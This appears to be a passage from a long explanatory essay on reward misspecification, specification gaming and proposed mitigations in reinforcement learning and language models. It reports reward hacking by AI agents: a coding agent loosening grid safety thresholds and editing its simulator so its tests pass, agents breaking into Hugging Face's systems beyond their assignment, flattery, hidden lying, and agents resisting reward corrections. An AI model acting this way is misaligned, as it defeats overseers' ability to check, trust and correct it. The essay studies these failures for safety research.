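Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline, and p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

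With a threshold of 0.5 and b at 0.01, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 2.33 bits, which is roughly the information needed to identify one good outcome. But the designer doesn't know which outcomes the environment will allow, so the reward has to identify enough good ones for at least one to be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, that takes about a million good outcomes, which is why the formula divides by p.

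| Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 bits |
| 1 in a thousand | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

In the table, lowering p alone raises the information the designer needs from less than a single letter of ordinary text to the contents of a large hard disk. When p is one in a million, the designer needs about as much information as there is in a short novel. When p is one in a trillion, learning the reward from human comparisons would be hopeless, because each choice between two options conveys at most one bit. The designer would need at least 2.3 trillion choices, and the largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiment had 300,000.

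The other factor matters much less. Lowering b from 0.01 to one in a million raises the bracket only from 2.3 to 9 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that in a realistic task, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Describing an outcome in full could take that much, but the designer only has to convey enough to pick out a good one. For the bracket to reach one terabyte with the same threshold, b would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Good outcomes might be that rare if nearly every detail of a long record had to be right, but people don't care about most of the details.

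### Keeping the lights on

The theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the true reward of any other, so an agent that learned a blackout in Leeds is bad would learn nothing about a blackout in Bradford. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

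This can change the answer completely. An agent that runs a power grid can't produce one exact sequence of sensor readings over a year, so every individual outcome has very low attainability. But it might be able to keep the power on in nine out of ten environments. If people were equally happy with every outcome in which the power stays on, p would be at least 0.9 and the bound would be no more than 2.6 bits.

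Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. They consider an environment without chance events and assume all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, so a group is no more attainable than any one of its members. The grid doesn't fit this assumption, because in any given year the weather rules out almost every exact sequence of readings, yet the agent may still be able to keep the power on.

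Their own example shows why such a broad group may not work either. A utility company rewards a coding agent for keeping outages low and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so its code still passes. The power stays on, but the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

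The outcomes in which the power stays on therefore don't all have the same true reward. The company would have to separate them by their safety thresholds and by everything else that matters, and each division makes the groups harder to reach. Like the parties to a contract, it would also overlook some of the divisions. The bound depends on how finely people's concerns divide the outcomes and on how reliably an agent could reach an acceptable group. Nobody has measured these for a real task, so the theorem doesn't show that a safe reward for running a grid would need an impractical amount of information.

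The theorem gives only a minimum, so a low bound doesn't show that a reward is safe. Suppose an agent can always shut itself down and leave everything as it was, and this counts as one outcome. Then p is 1 and the bound is tiny, but a designer could still write a reward that leads to disaster.

### Between too little and too much

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do better than either a useless one or an unlimited one. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. Start with a baseline that chooses among the best uninformed policies at random, then multiply the probability of each policy by

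e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and a higher λ shifts more probability towards policies with a high proxy reward.

Suppose about half the policies are good, with a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. Nearly all the rest are poor, with a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0. One policy in a million is an exploit, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 5.

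| λ | Probability of the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 95% | −0.91 |

The true reward improves slowly and then collapses, much as it did in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations. The best λ is close to 2, where the agent uses the exploit about once in 200 runs. A tester who watched 20 runs would have a 90 per cent chance of not seeing the exploit.

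The theorem guarantees that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some λ above 0 will beat the baseline, provided that some policies in the baseline are better than others. But it doesn't establish how strongly the designer should optimize the proxy. The proof uses a proxy whose errors are unrelated to the true reward, and shows only that a small enough amount of optimization toward it helps. With a weak proxy, the improvement may be tiny.

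### Changing the reward in time

A designer who can revise the reward is in a better position than the theorem assumes. In the social media feed example, the company could reward revenue until a reaches 9, where an extra unit of revenue is worth as much as an extra unit of well-being, and then stop. The company would get the best possible result even though its reward was always incomplete.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly revising the reward can keep improving outcomes in their model, but the proof needs strong assumptions. At each stage, the reward must cover the goods that matter most at the margin. The agent must not sacrifice an omitted good without getting something for it, must change the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and must not interfere with the revisions. If the agent may waste omitted goods, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch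 it off immediately.

Marklund and colleagues likewise regard continual learning of people's preferences as a promising solution, and they accept that a designer can usually fix a particular failure once it is identified. But they worry that too many failures are possible to exclude them all in advance. Revising the reward works best when performance declines gradually. In the example with λ, a designer who waited for the average to get clearly worse might not act until the agent was using the exploit in a quarter of its runs.

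### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses whichever policy earns the most proxy reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputes that training on a reward normally produces an agent that seeks it. During training, a high reward strengthens whatever computation in the network led to it, and the network doesn't need to represent the reward or aim for it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A robot trained with a reward of 1 for every can it picked up might not be one, since it would probably keep picking up cans if somebody disconnected the reward counter after training.

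In addition, this kind of training can reinforce only what the agent tries. If the exploit in the example comes up once in a million attempts and training lasts for 100,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent never tries it, and its high proxy reward has no effect. The calculation with λ assumed that the agent already knew the proxy reward of every policy.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead in a model of the environment. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern had objected that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. AlphaZero is a natural example, since it searches for moves that lead to the best predicted result.

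Training can steer an agent into an exploit even if the agent doesn't want reward. Pan and colleagues trained their traffic agents with a method that Turner's argument covers, and the larger networks still learned to block the ramp. Turner's objection is therefore stronger against predictions about what an agent will do after training, when it could get reward in a way it has never tried. Marklund and colleagues leave this case open. Developers usually stop training and release a system that no longer changes, and the theorem doesn't establish whether such a system would behave like a maximizer.

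### The coin at the end of the level

If training doesn't necessarily make an agent pursue its reward, then even a correct reward may fail to produce the goal the designer intended. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization* when the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right end of the level.

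*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on this version, with a reward for getting the coin, and then played levels where the coin was somewhere else. They skilfully avoided the obstacles, went past the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but in training an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same reward as one that headed right.

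A score alone can make an agent look more successful than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The researchers think the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position even a little during training largely solves the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. The reward function was unchanged. But the designer had to notice that the coin had always been in the same place, and in a more complex environment many other things might also coincide with the goal throughout training.

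## Richer specifications and what they cost

Moving the coin during training was enough to fix the CoinRun agent because its reward was already correct. When the reward leaves out part of the goal, the designer has to specify more than "win". Every way of doing this takes more human effort, and most give the agent something new to exploit.

### Limits beside the reward

A *constraint* is a limit on some quantity that the designer measures separately from the reward. The agent collects as much reward as it can while staying within the limit. For a self-driving car, the reward could cover speed and comfort, while the constraint allows at most one crash in 500,000 kilometres. In the earlier calculation, the designer had to convert that crash rate into a penalty of 500,000. With a constraint, the designer states only the rate, and the training program looks for the right penalty by raising it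 while the car crashes too often and lowering it when the car is safer than required.

Once the crash rate is below the limit, however, extra safety earns no reward. A car that meets the limit would earn no reward for halving its crash rate by arriving ten seconds later.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a related method on a robot in a grid of 25 squares, with a bin on one square and dirt on four others. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. The true reward counts only loads that reach the bin.

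Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that always used the rug got an average sensor count of 24.0 and delivered nothing. The one that always used the bin got 23.9 and delivered 3.6 loads out of 4. Osei then trained one agent on the sensor count alone, and another with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some.

| Agent | Final sensor count | Loads delivered | Rugs used |
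|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor count only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

A fixed penalty is not a true limit, but Osei also proves what a limit would guarantee. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession, so

rise in sensor count = loads delivered + loads covered + loads still carried

If the designer allows at most K loads in the last two groups, the number delivered can be at most K below the rise in the count. (Osei reports that the equation held exactly for both agents. But a final count of 23 means that three loads had disappeared, and the check for the first agent lists only two.)

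Subtracting the covered and carried loads from the rise in the count leaves the true reward, so a designer who knows enough to write this penalty could write the true reward instead. If the robot could also push dirt into a corner that the sensor didn't cover, the equation would no longer hold and the agent would have an exploit that carried no penalty.

The penalty also required demonstrations, because covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence that an untrained agent rarely completes by chance. Osei recorded 20 episodes of cleaning without covering dirt and used them for half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings and the agent went back towards delivering nothing. The demonstrations therefore probably account for some of the improvement. Even with them, the agent delivered only half the dirt, on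 the one layout it had trained on.

### Reading the reward as evidence

A constraint can cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) aims for an agent that is also careful about dangers its designer overlooked. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths instead of grass where it can. She tests it on lawns and paths. After its release, the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't mention. If it follows the reward exactly as written, it may drive straight in.

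Their method, *inverse reward design*, treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a reward that produced good behaviour in the places where she tested it. The agent considers many candidates for the true reward and gives each a probability:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate, a list of weights on features such as grass, dirt and lava, and P(w) is its probability before the robot sees Alice's reward. The list φ records how much of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in the test environment, so w·φ is that behaviour's score under the candidate. A higher β means more trust in Alice's skill as a designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate could look likely just because every behaviour scores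 highly under it.

Alice's tests contained no lava, so the lava entry in φ is 0 whichever reward she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the agent remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It does learn about grass, because a candidate that favoured grass would give her robot's behaviour a low score.

Uncertainty about the reward for entering lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the target is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot can reach the target in 4 steps by crossing one square of lava or in 8 steps by going around. The robot assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for entering lava.

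| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Around | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward would cross the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which compares the worst cases and sends the robot around. In their simulated world, this robot avoided lava even when Alice had given it no way to label lava. In another test, two sensors that had always indicated the same target began to give different readings. The robot that took Alice's reward literally followed the sensor her reward happened to use, while the risk-averse robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

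This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. If the unfamiliar square were a wooden bridge, the table would be the same and the robot would still take the long way round. A robot that treats everything new as possibly dangerous will be of little use in a place where much is new, unless it can ask someone.

The method also depends on Alice noticing mistakes during her tests. If her robot had driven through a flower bed and she had missed it, the formula would treat driving through the flower bed as acceptable to her. The agent also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over the candidates and a practical way to update it, but both are hard to provide for a car in traffic.

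The calculation is also demanding, because to find Z(w) exactly, the agent would have to plan its best behaviour under every reward that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut. The agent works out what the written reward would make it do in the test environment, pretends that an expert demonstrated this behaviour β times, and infers the true reward from the demonstrations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats each one as evidence. Writing separate rewards is easier than finding one formula that works everywhere.

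### Trusting uncertain rewards less

An agent can also use uncertainty while it is still training. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects scores for it from several annotators. When the networks disagree, the agent probably has too little experience of the situation, and when the annotators disagree, people may not be sure what they want. The method gives the reward less weight as either kind of disagreement grows.

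Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds than with standard methods, and almost no safety violations even with up to 30 per cent noise in the annotations. The three annotators were simulated, so the result doesn't show how much real people's disagreements would reveal.

The method assumes, as Singha states, that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest. Osei's robot could easily violate this assumption. Three people looking at a photograph of a rug on a floor might all call the floor clean, and after thousands of episodes with rugs, the networks' predictions would agree too. An exploit produces no disagreement if it looks good to everyone and the agent has practised it many times.

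### Judging the steps

A designer can judge how the agent reached a result instead of adding terms to the reward for that result. For language models that solve mathematics problems, this means using process rewards.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in written solutions. They trained one model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the model trained on final answers. In an earlier comparison on school arithmetic, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and that feedback on answers needed less human labelling. However, a model rewarded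 only for answers reached the right number through faulty reasoning more often than one given feedback on steps.

The case for process rewards is stronger when people care about the argument as well as the answer. When they care only about the answer and can check it, labeling each step may not be worth the cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards for its R1 model and reported in 2025 that it had given them up. It found that steps were hard to define and check, and that using a learned model to judge them led to reward hacking.

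Someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. If each valid step adds 0.1 and a correct answer adds 1, padding a solution with twenty trivial steps adds 2, twice as much as the answer. Multiplying the scores removes the incentive to pad but penalizes length. A careful 40-step proof with each step scored at 0.98 gets 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45, while a four-step bluff with each step scored at 0.9 gets 0.66.

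A stricter version ignores results and rewards each action only for how good it looks to a supervisor in advance. Suppose a chess master scores every move this way and the result of the game earns no reward. The program has no reason to edit the position file, even if the edit would win the game, because the master would score it badly. But the program also can't learn that a move is better than the master thinks. If TD-Gammon had been trained on experts' approval, it would have learned to slot as they did.

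### Written principles and a model to apply them

The master's knowledge is hard to write down, but people can describe some of what they want from an agent in ordinary language. A *rubric* lists the criteria for good work. A language model can mark each answer against the rubric, and the reward is the share of points the answer earns. In a related method, *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers using a short list of written principles, and its choices replace human ones in training a reward function.

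Principles are attractive because they can cover cases nobody listed. Someone writing a reward for carrying boxes has to mention the vase, whereas "don't damage other people's belongings" covers the vase and anything else people later leave on the floor, provided that the model applying it can identify belongings and the emergencies that justify breaking them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought an agent would need a similar ability to predict a community's judgments.

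Detailed rubrics take a lot of work to write. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped to write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model with rubrics as the reward, and it scored up to about 30 per cent higher on part of HealthBench than when the reward was a single overall mark from the judge. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so training on rubrics gave the model an advantage on the test that it might not have with patients.

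A rubric, like a contract, leaves some cases uncovered. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives 3 points for naming the likely cause of a symptom, 3 for advising when to see a doctor, 2 for asking about other medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that does all four but also recommends ten times the safe dose gets 10 out of 10, while a safe answer that misses only the points for plain language gets 8. Adding a criterion about doses fixes only this case. A broad principle such as "be safe" leaves fewer gaps, but then the judge decides what is safe, and the agent can learn to write whatever the judge accepts.

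Broad principles also hide the trade-offs that a reward function makes explicit. If a list includes both "be helpful" and "avoid harm", their relative weight is somewhere in the judge's network, where the designer can't read it. Whoever writes the list still has great influence. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, points out that a human always chooses what a machine-learning system optimizes, and mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote its constitution without a public convention.

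### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can also draft the reward function itself, as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, mostly used small grid worlds where an agent must complete several steps in order, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of each task and wrote extra rewards to guide the agent. In a second version, the researchers trained an agent briefly on the draft, ran automatic checks for common faults and sent the findings back to Haiku, up to three times. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded at the end of training.

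| Task | No added reward | First draft | Revised draft | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large room | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Blocked door | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Drafts helped most on the first two tasks, where agents rarely succeeded without them but the steps to success were clear. In the lava and four-room tasks, the average agent did better with no added reward.

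The quality of a first draft was also largely a matter of luck. In the large room with the key and door, Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across drafts, but only 0.3 points when they repeated the training with the same draft. One bad draft gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. If the goal is worth 1, fifty steps earn as much as reaching it, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in about 5 per cent of episodes. The researchers call this mistake *reward flooding*, and Randløv and Alstrøm made it with their bicycle in the 1990s.

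Other drafts contained mistakes about the program's interface, such as using the code for one action in place of another. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface fully.

The prompt for a revision also listed common faults to avoid, so the improvement shown in the table may not come from revision alone. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects. When Haiku received only the agent's scores and a request to improve the reward, success in the corridor task was 11.5 per cent. When it received the scores and the list of faults, but no diagnosis of its draft, success was 70.7 per cent. The researchers then added the same list and a full description of the interface to the prompt for the first drafts, and repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences between first and revised drafts was statistically significant after correction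 for multiple comparisons. Most of the benefit may therefore come from warning the model about known mistakes beforehand.

One of the automatic checks flagged a draft for possible hacking if the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. This check may have hurt performance. In a small test with three runs per version, removing it raised the success rate in the corridor task from 71 to 100 per cent, apparently because it had been flagging drafts that worked.

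Checking a draft and revising it both require knowing how often the agent succeeds. In these worlds a program can detect whether the agent reached the goal, so the language model only has to write the guidance towards it. For a car, the designer would have to define a good trip before anyone could tell a good draft from a bad one.

### Rewards that adapt to the user

Any of these specifications could be wrong when the designer finishes it, so a natural next step is to let users correct it. In *The Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton propose a reward that adjusts automatically to users' corrections. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and they note that many real-world measurements could serve as rewards, such as profit, exam results, energy use and heart rate.

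A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit each user. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent learns to maximize the current combination, while the network adjusts the combination to improve the user's reported satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of independent learning.

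Silver has described how a reward that adapts to human feedback might prevent a well-known disaster from philosophy, in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He argues that as soon as the paperclips began to distress people, their feedback would change the reward. He adds that the approach needs much more research to make it safe.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied to them in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the proposed reward would make it dangerous. He first argues that an agent could raise a measurement such as a step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Feedback is also a measurement, so the agent could raise it by pressuring the user to give good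 reports.

In his view, the second level doesn't help, however cleverly it chooses, if every combination of weights available to it is dangerous. He imagines a reward with a hundred adjustable weights and calls the space of possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit".

Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and training them again. He expects this to stop working once agents plan well enough to treat a correction as an obstacle. An agent might also resist a change because training has given it goals of its own. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug, although the brain's reward system would favour it, and to people with an addiction who take medicine to block the drug's effects. Both groups act on what they value now to control what they will find rewarding later.

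In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes adds that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 for a lie that improves the user's opinion and loses 10 if the user discovers it. Lying then increases its expected reward whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to 1 per cent, but gives the agent more reason to get good at hiding things. Byrnes thinks a safe reward would have to depend partly on what happens inside the agent, as he believes human social instincts do, and says he doesn't yet know how to write one.

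The two sides disagree mainly about how much power the agent has. If a fitness assistant can only send messages, many settings of its reward are harmless, and a user who gets annoyed can correct the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated revision works in this situation, where the world changes slowly and the agent can't interfere with the revisions. Silver's paperclip example needs the same conditions, because the distress has to arrive while people can still do something about it. Byrnes describes an agent for which neither condition holds. His examples show that Silver and Sutton still need to explain how to keep those conditions in place for the very capable agents they have in mind.

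Byrnes's argument also assumes that such an agent would pursue its reward, or something close to it, in situations that never came up in training. Turner's objection to this assumption doesn't apply here, because Byrnes is writing about agents that plan ahead.

In a comment under his 2025 article, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without any new ideas, since flagrant cheating is easy to spot and penalize. Cheating rates varied widely in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that ordinary correction has worked for some models but not others, though the models with low rates may have recognized that they were being tested.

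### The case for simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that leading AI companies train their models on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and that this leads to cheating, overconfidence and flattery. His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside its assignment, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

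Acemoglu suspects the trouble comes from using one network for everything. Companies train the same model for coding, then law, then advanced mathematics, and each round adjusts the whole network to score well on another measure. He thinks this may distort the model's behaviour in general, though he says nobody can know for sure. He favours systems limited to a clearly defined domain, such as legal work, with simpler metrics that are harder to game.

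Acemoglu blames narrow metrics but recommends simple ones for systems that are themselves narrow. The best evidence for his position is chess, where AlphaZero's simple reward was safe because the program could only make legal moves. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking also supports his suspicion of broader systems, since a model that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave in other work.

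But few domains are as closed as chess. A legal assistant might be judged by the share of cases it wins, which it could raise by turning away anyone with a difficult case. It may take ten years to find out whether a contract is well drafted. A narrow domain limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't make the metric hard to game. And as the coding agents showed, an agent often needs broad access to do its job.

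Gans objects that confining AI to safe domains would prevent the experiments through which people discover what it is good for, and leave those experiments to a few companies. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people do with one another's faults. That works for mistakes that people can notice and undo, so Gans, like Silver, relies on people noticing the harm in time.

The approaches compare as follows.

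| Approach | What it asks of people | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | List the harms, measure them and set limits | Exploits that somebody has already thought of | The agent finds an unlisted exploit, or uses up all the harm the limit allows |
| Inverse reward design | Record the test environments and supply candidate rewards | Confident action where the tests gave no guidance | The agent avoids harmless novelties, or copies mistakes that the designer missed in testing |
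| Discounting uncertain rewards | Have several annotators score the same behaviour | Heavy reliance on rewards that are in doubt | Everyone agrees on a wrong score |
| Process rewards | Label steps, or train a model to judge them | Credit for right answers with bad reasoning | The agent pads or bluffs, or learns to satisfy the judge |
| Approval of each action | Judge actions before their results are known | Schemes that pay off only later and look bad in advance | The agent can't improve on its supervisor's judgment |
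| Rubrics and principles | Write criteria and settle whose principles to use | Some harms that nobody listed individually | The agent exploits gaps in the rubric or weaknesses in the judge |
| Rewards drafted by a language model | Describe the task and provide a test of success | Some of the labour of writing rewards for progress | A draft floods the agent with reward for activity, or the test of success is itself wrong |
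| Rewards that adapt to feedback | Report problems as they arise | Persistent faults that users can see | The agent hides the harm, influences the feedback or acts before anyone can respond |
| Simple metrics in narrow domains | Find a metric that is hard to game and give up some uses | Damage outside the domain | The domain has no such metric, or the work needs wider access |
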